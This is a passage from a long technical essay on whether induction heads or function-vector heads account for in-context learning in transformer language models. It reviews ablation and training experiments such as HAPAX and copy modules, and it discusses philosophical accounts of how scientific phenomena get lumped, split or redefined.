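Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference, again with exclusion, on 10,000 ordinary texts. By this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. The gap narrowed as models got larger. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had about as much effect as removing random heads.

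The same ablation method therefore suggests that induction heads matter more on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, and that FV heads matter more on the measure most other researchers use. But the narrowing gap is evidence against the 2022 hypothesis even on the first measure, because that hypothesis was mainly about large models.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) repeated these ablations on newly trained models. In an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing FV heads again lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more.

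They also measured how much the loss rose at each position when they removed 9% of the heads. Apart from the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss by a similar amount throughout the text, whereas the effect of removing induction heads grew with position. This explains how the rankings can reverse, as these invented losses show:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
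|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without FV heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.30 |

Removing the FV heads raises the loss more than removing the induction heads does, both early and late in the text, but the difference between the early and late losses changes only when the induction heads are removed. In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads even late in the text. A larger effect on the token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that induction heads matter more for predicting late tokens.

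The balance also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared the ordinary model with two others. The "grown" model started training with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of layers until it had 36. The "looped" model runs one block of layers twice for each text it processes. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually raised the loss on late tokens more than removing FV heads did.

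FV heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. But the comparison suggests that the relative importance of FV heads and induction heads can vary between transformers.

### Which heads exclusion leaves in place

Exclusion leaves in the model any head that is among the best at both tasks. If the strongest induction heads also carry function vectors, the induction group loses them, and it would be unsurprising if removing the rest had only a small effect.

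Yin and Steinhardt's results limit this objection. In seven models no head was in both top sets, so the full top 2% of induction heads could still be removed together. They also applied the exclusion in both directions, and removing FV heads did a lot of damage even when the best induction heads stayed in place. They use this result to argue against the idea that FV heads work by combining induction with something else, because FV heads without strong induction scores should then matter less.

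A head that only copies should also score low for FV and remain in the induction group, because the FV score depends on the head's average output, and averaging over prompts with different answers mostly removes information about any one answer. Tasks with a few fixed labels are an exception, because a head that copies the labels may have an average output that favours all of them.

However, the FV heads left after exclusion still show some induction. A head that ranks above 94% of others for induction is outside the top 2%, so it can still be removed as an FV head. The experiment shows that keeping the strongest prefix matchers isn't enough to preserve few-shot accuracy, but prefix matching may still contribute in the heads whose removal lowers it.

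Looser definitions of induction make the division even harder. Most of Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads would count as FV heads under exclusion, although they do something similar to induction on the roles in patterns such as ABA.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this connection in Gemma 2-2B, using prompts with no examples. Adding a function vector for the rule raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. The researchers then repeated the test without some of the heads:

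| Heads removed | ABA, with vector | ABB, with vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% |
| 7 symbolic induction heads | 65% | 89% |
| 9 retrieval heads | 13% | 29% |

The vector could largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to find the right word and copy it. So even when a function vector supplies the rule, the model may depend on copying to produce the answer, and a large effect from removing FV heads doesn't rule this out.

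### The choice of tasks

Yin and Steinhardt's explanation of the earlier results is incomplete. At most 15% of the top induction heads in their models were also top FV heads. If the same is true of Llama-3-8B, only one or two of the ten heads in Crosbie and Shutova's smaller ablation were top FV heads, and the explanation requires those heads to have caused most of a 32-point drop on the repetition task.

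The task itself may explain more of the drop. To recognize "XHXH", a model has to detect that a pair of letters repeats, which induction heads help with by attending from the second "X" to the first "H". Removing them could therefore stop the model from detecting the repetition in the new string, even if it could still learn from the labelled examples. The word pairs are a better test because nothing repeats within a pair. With ten examples and two labels, removing 1% of heads caused a smaller drop on the word pairs, but the drops with four labels were still large.

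Yin and Steinhardt's tasks probably favour FV heads. They class 32 of their 45 tasks, including those they used to find FV heads, as abstractive, meaning the answer can't be copied literally from the prompt. An average over mostly abstractive tasks would make induction heads look unimportant even if models relied on them whenever the answer could be copied.

Researchers identify induction heads by their attention on random tokens, but they identify FV heads by measuring which heads improve answers on few-shot tasks, so it is less surprising that removing FV heads damages few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt tested on tasks they had not used for scoring, which guards against heads that matter for only one task. But 11 of the 19 test tasks came from the same collection as the scoring tasks, so the scoring may still partly favor FV heads.

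Some tasks depend mainly on neither induction heads nor FV heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave a model 16 sums whose answers were all too high by one, as in "3 + 4 = 8", followed by a new sum. The model continued the pattern correctly 86% of the time. After the researchers removed six heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time. These heads are part of a circuit that resembles the induction circuit, but they carry the function "add one" instead of copying a token. None of them were FV heads. Removing heads can therefore show which ones a particular task needs without showing which ones few-shot learning needs in general.

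### Replacements and opposing effects

Removing a head can also understate its importance, because weaker induction heads can take over from a stronger one. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of the heads at once, which should also remove many of the replacements, but other parts of the network could still compensate.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text with short repeated strings of random tokens mixed in. The repeated strings made induction heads more active, but removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot performance most in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz concluded that the added strings had spread induction over more heads, so each one mattered less. Removing heads can therefore have a weak effect even when a model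 uses induction, because other heads can still perform it.

In all the models, removing these heads did more damage than removing random ones, which seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's findings. But the models were small, and Sabry and Belz didn't exclude FV heads. They also removed the top 2% of heads in each layer. Since a layer had only 12 to 24 heads, this presumably meant removing at least one per layer, or about 4–8% of all heads.

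A group's effect can also look small because its members work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested Pythia models on prompts with four examples of a hidden rule, such as labelling a pair of numbers "A" if they add up to more than 7. Among the heads that responded to the labels in the examples, some ("writers") supported the right answer and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. To measure a group $G$, Wang compared the log-odds of the right label with and without the group:

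$$\delta_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{without } G}(\text{right})}{p_{\text{without } G}(\text{wrong})} - \log\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})}\right]$$

In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writer heads lowered the log-odds by 0.25, and removing the canceller heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect, so testing only the combined group would have hidden their separate effects.

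Wang's experiments didn't include induction heads, but the same problem could affect them. Crosbie and Shutova, and Yin and Steinhardt, both selected heads by where they attend, without checking whether they copy. A group chosen this way could include heads that match prefixes but suppress the matched token, and removing that group might do less damage than removing only the heads that copy.

*Reading Without a Reader* compared the strongest induction head with both the feed-forward block in its layer and 24 random heads. Removing the induction head reduced copying clearly more than removing random heads in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that feed-forward blocks are important in larger models too, since OPT-66B could lose a much smaller share of these blocks than of its attention heads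 without much harm.

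## Training models with little pressure to copy

Induction heads might perform in-context learning in a finished model, or a model might have to form them during training before it can learn in context. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might need induction heads early in training and replace them later, or it might depend on them at the end only because they happened to form first. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from a finished model can show that the model needs it, but not that in-context learning developed because the circuit formed. To test the claim about training, researchers have to change how a model trains. Olsson and colleagues did this with smeared keys, but they measured the result only by the token-loss difference.

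### Induction heads as a stepping stone

Yin and Steinhardt scored the attention heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and FV heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). The average induction score of the top heads rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while their average FV score rose gradually until the end of training.

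Many of the heads that ended up in the top 2% for FV had earlier scored about as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head, since the final induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before FV heads appeared. The early gains must therefore come from something other than strong FV heads, and induction heads are an obvious candidate. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads copied single tokens early in training.

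But induction heads often change during training, whether or not they become FV heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked them in three models with about a billion parameters. Induction appeared early, after roughly 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B, but different heads performed it later, and some of the strongest early heads stopped showing the pattern. If this is common, some FV heads would be former induction heads even if induction gave them no advantage. A better test would be to compare how often former induction heads and other heads in the same layers become FV heads.

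Kapl and colleagues found that when their 3-billion-parameter "grown" model gained new layers early in training, its prefix-matching and FV scores dropped together, then recovered. This would make sense if FV heads depended on induction, but adding layers disturbs the whole network, so the shared drop is weak evidence of that dependence.

### Precursors, or heads with mixed functions

Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures about these heads. They seem to favour the idea that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, with the model learning the simpler mechanism first and then replacing it with one that works better. This fits the one-way change in the scores, the later appearance of FV heads in deeper layers, and the small effect of removing induction heads with low FV scores from fully trained models. But it doesn't explain why some FV heads have low induction scores throughout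 training.

Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with some other function. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention pattern had to serve several purposes, even though the head still did induction. This would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated. But the ablations of fully trained models are evidence against it, unless the FV heads with weaker induction scores also rely on induction.

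Even if the precursor conjecture is right about these heads, they may not need to start as induction heads. Ordinary text repeats itself so often that copying is useful early in training to any head that can look back at earlier tokens. If copying didn't help, the same head might learn to carry a task without learning induction first. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

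### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a related experiment, but they removed the reward for copying instead of the heads. They called the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. During training, a token doesn't count towards the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the text:

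$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The method leaves out the positions in $\mathcal{M}$ and keeps the rest, which form $\mathcal{U}$. In "kite seven under plum oval kite seven under plum oval", the last four words are in $\mathcal{M}$ because each completes a pair that appeared earlier. The second "kite" is in $\mathcal{U}$ because "oval kite" is a new pair. The model still reads the tokens in $\mathcal{M}$.

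The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens each, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. They also trained a control model for the first 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at random.

To test copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At step 5,000, the normal model was right 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. Because the control did almost as well as the normal model, the HAPAX model's failure comes from which tokens it missed in training rather than how many.

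HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. A token counts toward the loss only if it has never followed the current token earlier in that text, so a model that copies an earlier continuation at those positions is always wrong. If "the boat" has appeared once, the model gets no credit for predicting "boat" after the next "the", but the loss penalizes it for predicting "boat" when a different word follows. HAPAX therefore trains the model to avoid copying, which affects how to read its test scores.

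### Abstractive tasks without the phase change

Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the question.

| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
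|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, such as capitalization (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well as the normal one overall, and better when the examples never contained the answer. On capital cities, it scored 42.3% in both versions, while the normal model scored 29.6% and 30.7%. Accuracy on most tasks improved with five examples instead of one, so both models were using the examples and not just what they had learned in training.

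The HAPAX model's seven-point lead when the correct answer is excluded from the examples probably overstates its ability. The sentiment task has only two labels, "positive" and "negative", so if the correct label is excluded, all five examples have the wrong one. A model that avoids repeating earlier answers will then tend to be right. In a later comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 86.7% on sentiment with the answer excluded but only 28.8% in the ordinary version. A model that could recognize sentiment reliably would score well in both.

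The ordinary version has the opposite bias, because the normal model can do well by repeating a label. The billion-parameter normal model scored 64.6% on sentiment, but 2.7% when the answer was excluded from the examples. The fairest comparison is probably on word forms, word meanings and translation, where the answer rarely appears among the examples anyway. The HAPAX model did better on both sets of tasks, though avoiding earlier answers may have helped it a little there too.

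The timing is stronger evidence than the final scores against the phase change being a stepping stone to abstractive ability. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of normal and HAPAX models from different random starting points. With answers excluded, the accuracy of both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at the same time. In the normal models, the token-loss difference had already peaked by step 1,600. The normal models therefore gained abstractive ability well after their phase change, and the HAPAX models gained it at the same time as the normal models without having a phase change.

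This also suggests another explanation for the early rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt saw. Some of the rise may come from copying labels from the examples, which induction heads could do without learning the task.

FV heads and concept heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing FV heads reduced its few-shot accuracy more than removing the best prefix-matching heads did. So FV heads can develop without the usual burst of induction heads. This is evidence against the precursor conjecture if the conjecture means that FV heads *must* start as induction heads. The conjecture could still be right about how most FV heads develop in normal training.

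### The token-loss difference on tokens that copying can't predict

The token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats in the extra normal models and then settled at about 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, even as their accuracy on abstractive tasks improved.

To see how copying can produce this difference, suppose that an earlier pair predicts the token at position *t* in a share $r_t$ of texts. If $C_t$ is the average loss on those tokens and $N_t$ the average loss on the rest, then

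$$L_t = r_t\,C_t + (1-r_t)\,N_t$$

Repeated pairs become more common later in a text. Suppose they account for 10% of tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500, and the model starts with a loss of 3 nats on every token, so the token-loss difference between the two positions is zero. If the model then learns to copy and its loss on repeated pairs drops to 1 nat, its average loss falls to 2.8 nats at position 50 and 2.4 at position 500. The token-loss difference is now 0.4 nats, though the model has improved only at copying.

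Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure on texts where an earlier pair predicted neither the 50th nor the 500th token, which leaves $N_{50} - N_{500}$. On this measure, the sudden jump disappeared and the normal and HAPAX models no longer differed significantly. The HAPAX model had a lower loss at both positions. They concluded that the original measure mostly reflects copying, at least in these models. This agrees with ablations of finished models, where removing induction heads affects the token-loss difference more than it affects few-shot accuracy.

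The recomputed measure has its own bias because it excludes the tokens that literal copying predicts correctly. Literal copying is always wrong on the remaining tokens, and a model has more chances to make this mistake late in a text. These errors could hide some of the improvement from other uses of context. Still, the approximate matching in the 2022 hypothesis could help on many of these tokens. If it had appeared suddenly and made a large difference, the recomputed measure should still show some sign of a jump.

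### The copying that survived

HAPAX reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Şahin and colleagues report that by the end of training, accuracy on random strings was 66% lower than in the normal model. It was still roughly 30%, about twice what it was at step 5,000, so the model gradually learned some copying despite HAPAX.

Prefix matching also developed in the HAPAX model, but in fewer heads. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads abruptly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the HAPAX model only one did, after a gradual rise. The extra pairs of models gave similar results, with eight and nine heads under normal training compared with one and two under HAPAX.

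Six of the HAPAX model's ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two of ten in the normal model. These six aren't induction heads by the 2022 definition, which requires copying as well as prefix matching.

The researchers suggest that prefix matching persists because previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as combining the tokens of a multi-token word, and their output is available to later heads. To test this, they inserted the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Scores also rose for two of the three heads that ended up best at prefix matching under HAPAX, so part of the tendency seems to come from the random starting weights.

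The increase is small, though, and HAPAX itself may reward prefix matching, because a model has to find what followed a word last time to avoid repeating it. The six heads that lowered the probability of the matched token fit this explanation well.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can develop abstractive in-context learning without abruptly forming many strong induction heads. The model might still need some prefix matching, which a few weak heads could provide.

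A stricter version of HAPAX comes closer to testing that possibility. It also leaves out near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and removes 52.5% of the tokens overall. The model could hardly copy random strings, yet it scored 29.1% on capitals, almost the same as the normal model. It also translated better, at 7.9% against 4.3%. But its average over all 34 tasks was only 10.9%, or 12.8% with answers excluded. This could mean that approximate copying matters for the other tasks, or just that the model lost too much useful training.

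Absolute accuracy was also low. The billion-parameter HAPAX model got about 2% of antonyms and of Polish translations right, and the normal model did no better, so these tasks are weak evidence of what either kind of training makes possible. The 2.8-billion-parameter models did somewhat better, averaging 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without. The main runs lasted 19,900 steps, about 14% of a full Pythia run, and FV heads in Pythia keep getting stronger long after that. Induction heads could still be necessary for abilities that need a larger model or longer training.

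The results on extractive tasks mostly support the importance of copying. When the task was to pick the first of three words, the normal model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. A normal model may also come to depend on parts of the induction circuit for tasks it could have learned without them. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero but hurt the HAPAX model less.

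### Other ways to change how induction heads form

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads more directly. They added a term to the loss that penalized prefix-matching attention. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model could still copy because it had learned to attend one position away from the usual place, where it could read the token it needed. A model with a low prefix-matching score may therefore still be able to copy.

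Another experiment reset the weights of any head that scored above 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed three times as many induction heads as usual. Training seems to produce copying one way or another, as long as copying lowers the loss.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the reward for copying in both directions, using two-layer models with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. They first estimated how each head responds to a little extra training weight on each token:

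$$\chi^{h}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_h,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

Here $\phi_h$ is how much the average loss $L$ changes when only head *h*'s weights vary, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token *y* after the text *x*. The covariance is over many small variations of the trained weights. One pattern in these numbers separated tokens that complete a repeated pair from other tokens, and the induction circuit from the rest of the model.

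Wang and Murfet then trained new models, giving the tokens that fit this pattern most strongly zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, with four models for each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With higher weights, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of one usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. This is good causal evidence that repeated pairs in the training data produce induction heads. It doesn't show what depends on induction heads, because the experiment measured the heads and the loss but not performance on few-shot tasks.

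The effects of changing the data may be harder to follow in larger models. When Chen and colleagues changed the training data behind induction heads in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, most heads' induction scores moved in the same direction. In a model with 160 million parameters, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, apparently to compensate. A researcher who tracked only one head could therefore misjudge how much induction the model had lost.

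Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, did roughly the opposite of HAPAX by giving models a separate module for copying. The module assigns a share α(τ) of its attention to each earlier position τ, and the model mixes the result with its ordinary prediction:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau = v}\alpha(\tau)$$

The model learns when to raise λ, which determines how much it relies on copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with the module had 4 attention heads with an induction score above 0.3 on a repeated string of 64 random tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. But the models with the module that used full attention in at least some layers copied long random strings almost perfectly, while ordinary models got worse as the strings got longer. So the number of induction heads in a model isn't a good measure of how well it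 copies.

Few-shot scores on LongBench, a test that uses long texts, also improved, from 20.7 to 28.3 in the model with full attention. The module itself copies, so this result doesn't show that few-shot learning can work without copying. Better copying also may not have caused the improvement, because the module gives the rest of the model a more direct training signal, and most of the module's overall benefit disappeared when the researchers blocked that signal.

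## Was in-context learning explained, split or redefined?

Induction heads account for much more of the token-loss difference than of few-shot accuracy, so whether they explain in-context learning depends on what the term means. Biologists and neuroscientists have often redescribed a phenomenon while trying to explain it, and philosophers of science disagree about when this is justified.

### A mechanism is always a mechanism for something

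The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for it. What belongs to a mechanism therefore depends on the phenomenon being explained. In Llama-2-7b, for example, the heads that copy single tokens run on every prompt. They are part of the mechanism for repeating nonsense strings but, judging by the ablations, not part of the mechanism for translating a list of words.

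A description of a phenomenon normally covers what happens and the conditions that bring it about or prevent it. The two meanings of in-context learning differ on all of these:

| | Few-shot learning | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model answers a new question more accurately | The average loss is lower at token 500 than at token 50 |
| When it happens | The prompt contains worked examples | The text is long enough and the model has been through the phase change |
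| What weakens it | Shuffled answers, on some tasks | Training that doesn't reward copying |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of a neural network should account for how it generalizes to data it hasn't seen. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's intermediate steps, not only its outputs, on a particular distribution of inputs. By this standard, the two-head circuit could be a faithful explanation of what a model does with repeated random strings but a poor one of what it does with "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

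### Reconstituting, lumping and splitting

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson introduced the idea that scientists "reconstitute" phenomena, which others call recharacterization, while working out the mechanisms behind them. In a standard example from genetics, researchers first tried to match each gene to a visible trait, but most traits depend on many genes. They then matched each gene to an enzyme, which is a more direct product of the gene. They were still explaining what a gene does, but they now described that in terms of enzymes rather than traits.

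Carl Craver, another philosopher, describes two mistakes that can lead to this kind of revision. In a lumping error, scientists treat two phenomena with different mechanisms as one. In a splitting error, they treat one phenomenon as several.

Memory is the usual example of lumping. After an operation that removed much of his hippocampus, the patient H.M. could no longer form memories of events. He could still learn new skills, though he didn't remember having practised them. Many researchers concluded that "memory" had lumped together memory for events and memory for skills, which have different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues compare their own indirect approach to neuroscience that studies patients with brain injuries and follows how the brain develops.

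Craver did not think that every difference in mechanism called for a split. His paper *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) compares the memory case with a deceptively similar argument, by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, that the self is an illusion.

David Colaço goes further and denies that finding different mechanisms is normally what justifies a new description. His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after stimulation. Researchers first described it in the rabbit hippocampus, and later found that some similar effects elsewhere in the brain don't depend on the same receptor. Before splitting the phenomenon, they checked what triggered each effect, how strong it was and how long it lasted. The triggers differed, and stimulation that produces the hippocampal effect can even block some of the others. Colaço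 argues that only this later evidence justified the split.

By his criterion, researchers should change a description when the evidence contradicts something it specifies, either because the stated conditions produce a different result or because the result occurs under conditions the description rules out. A difference in mechanism is a reason to suspend judgement and investigate further, because two mechanisms can start under the same conditions and have the same effect. He makes an exception when the conditions that start a mechanism are demonstrably incompatible with those in the description, in which case the mechanism is evidence against the description.

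Induction heads are a good example of how different circuits can produce the same behavior. If Olsson and colleagues are right about GPT-2, it completes repeated strings by pointer arithmetic, while their own models use previous-token heads to shift the keys. The prompts and completions are the same in both cases, and nobody has proposed treating string repetition as two phenomena because the circuits differ.

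### The bump came first

Mechanistic explanations are supposed to start with the phenomenon. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes explaining neural networks by first characterizing the phenomenon and then identifying the mechanism responsible for it.

The 2022 work began with an unexplained event in training, and in-context learning came in later as a description of what had changed. According to the paper's statement of author contributions, Chris Olah, one of its senior authors, first found the "induction bump" in the training curve of a two-layer model. He then had the idea of checking which aspects of the loss on individual tokens changed most over the bump, which led him to the connection with in-context learning.

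There is nothing improper about that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also say that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon, but that studying a model's behaviour can reveal new things to explain. The bump was one of these. The statement also doesn't show when anyone first suspected that induction heads caused it, since the name "induction bump" could easily have come later.

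The order affects how much the timing evidence is worth. It isn't surprising that a search for whatever changes most during a period finds something that changes sharply then. In the model where Olah made the connection, the match between the bump and the improvement on later tokens is therefore partly a product of the search. This applies less to the models the team examined afterwards, and to the smeared-key experiment, where the researchers predicted in advance that the change would move.

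The order also leaves open whether in-context learning was the right name for what had changed. The paper could have described the change at the bump more narrowly, for example as "the model learns to reuse sequences from earlier in the text". That description would have fitted the Harry Potter examples at least as well, and it would have made the paper less ambitious.

### From the measure to the phenomenon

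The disputed inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference.
2. The token-loss difference is in-context learning.
3. Therefore, induction heads account for most in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues never present their argument in this form, and they hedge the conclusion. But the claim people usually quote doesn't follow from their measurements without an argument like this one.

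The first premise is well supported for small models without feed-forward layers, but much less well supported for large ones. The meaning of "induction heads" can also shift here, from heads that pass the random-token test to the hypothesized circuits that do approximate matching.

The second premise is the more serious problem, because "is" could mean at least three things:

| What "is" means | What follows |
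|---|---|
| By definition: we use "in-context learning" as a name for this difference | The conclusion is the first premise in other words |
| As an indicator: the difference tends to rise and fall with in-context learning | The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise |
| As an identity: the difference and few-shot learning are the same thing | The conclusion follows, but the premise is false |

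The paper mostly uses the first meaning. It states this choice, and later adds that this meaning covers every way a model adapts to, or recognizes, what is going on in the context.

However, much of the conclusion's interest comes from the other conception of in-context learning, as few-shot learning. The researchers introduce the topic by mentioning translation, question-answering and arithmetic, and they say that using one model for many tasks changes the economics of training. In the discussion, they call in-context learning a capability "the community is excited about", and they acknowledge elsewhere that this excitement was mainly about few-shot learning. A reader can accept the premise as a definition and then take the conclusion as a claim about the capability.

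The second meaning, the indicator, needs a premise such as "whatever accounts for most of an indicator accounts for most of what it indicates". This fails whenever the indicator gives little weight to the part that people care about. Suppose that a model's token-loss difference of 0.40 nats consists of 0.34 from repeated text, 0.055 from the subject and style of the document, and 0.005 from completing lists of examples. If a mechanism accounts for a share $a_k$ of each contribution $\Delta_k$, its share of the total is

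$$\frac{\sum_k a_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k \Delta_k}$$

A mechanism that did all of the repetition and nothing else would account for 0.34 of the 0.40 token-loss difference, or 85%, without completing any lists. If the three uses of context counted equally, it would account for a third. Whether a mechanism explains "most" in-context learning therefore depends on how the uses are weighted. The token-loss difference weights each use by how much it improves predictions between two particular positions in ordinary text.

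The third meaning is the easiest to rule out. Few-shot accuracy depends heavily on model size and the token-loss difference barely does, so the two can't be identical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the few-shot meaning and states that in-context learning emerges only in large models, originally at around 100 billion parameters. The experiments on models with a few billion parameters show that this threshold is too high.

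### A more general description

On the most favourable reading, the 2022 paper described in-context learning more generally and explained part of what that description covers. Kaplan and colleagues had plotted loss by position two years earlier, so the measure wasn't made to fit induction heads. It also served Olsson and colleagues' stated aim of connecting the loss curves of whole models to individual circuits, much as statistical physics connects temperature and pressure to the motion of particles. Few-shot accuracy on a handful of tasks would have suited that aim poorly, because it hardly shows up in the loss. Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on what researchers want to do with the explanation, and the same could apply to choosing which phenomenon to explain.

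Lampinen and colleagues give the best argument for a broad description. They count a task as requiring context if the best possible policy (here, a way of predicting) does better with everything seen so far than with only the current observation and its position:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\ldots,o_t))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))\big]$$

(The paper prints the inequality reversed, but the text makes the intended direction clear.) They propose that training on any such task produces some kind of in-context learning. Their simplest case is a model that sees a vector, waits and then has to reproduce it. The model can do this with vectors it never saw in training, so it isn't just recalling something stored in its weights, even though the task hardly looks like learning.

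They also argue that the simple and advanced cases are related. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to connect "too big" with the trophy. If the last word is "small", the answer is the suitcase. The reader takes a link between objects and properties from the sentence and applies it to a new question, roughly as a few-shot prompt requires. If models learn the advanced skill by building on the simple one, it makes sense to study them together.

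Interest in a broad meaning of in-context learning persists. *Nested Learning* (2025) objects that researchers narrowed a general idea from Brown and colleagues to transformers trained to predict the next token. It returns to what it calls the most general definition, a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

One objection to the broad definition is that it includes nearly everything a language model does. Olsson and colleagues concede that using earlier elements to predict later ones is, in a sense, the purpose of a sequence model. Another objection is that the token-loss difference, the 2022 score, doesn't measure the broad phenomenon well. When a one-layer model predicts "mind" after "keep … in", it uses a word before the current one, so it seems to meet the broad definition. Yet one-layer models have only a small token-loss difference. Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX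 models got better at abstractive tasks while their token-loss difference was negative. These models were learning in context under the broad definition, but judged by the token-loss difference, they would seem to be getting worse at it.

So defending the broad description doesn't necessarily mean defending the score. Lampinen and colleagues present their view as a reason to study more kinds of in-context learning. They expect that different kinds may have mechanisms that interact or interfere, and they don't claim that one mechanism produces most of them.

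This reading would gain support if different uses of context improved together. Researchers could measure how well many models repeat strings, track names, adopt a style, follow instructions and complete lists of examples at different points in training. If a single score predicted most of the variation in all five, the broad description would correspond to a real shared ability. The score would also have to predict this variation among models of the same size and at the same stage of training, because bigger and longer-trained models tend to be better at all five tasks.

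### Several phenomena under one name

The experiments since 2022 suggest that "in-context learning" covers at least four things. Their descriptions differ without any reference to attention heads:

| Phenomenon | What the prompt must contain | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | An exact copy of the current sequence | Continues it, even if it is nonsense |
| Estimation from context | Several matches with different continuations | Gives each continuation a probability close to its frequency |
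| Copying of meanings | A word or name that means something to the model | Produces that meaning, perhaps in another language |
| Task identification | Examples or an instruction | Gives an answer that need not be in the prompt |

On Craver's account, treating repeating nonsense and translating as one phenomenon would be a lumping error, since removing different heads damages different abilities. On Colaço's criterion, the ablations aren't enough to split the two, because they show only that a model uses different parts for each. That is a reason to check whether the behaviours differ in other ways.

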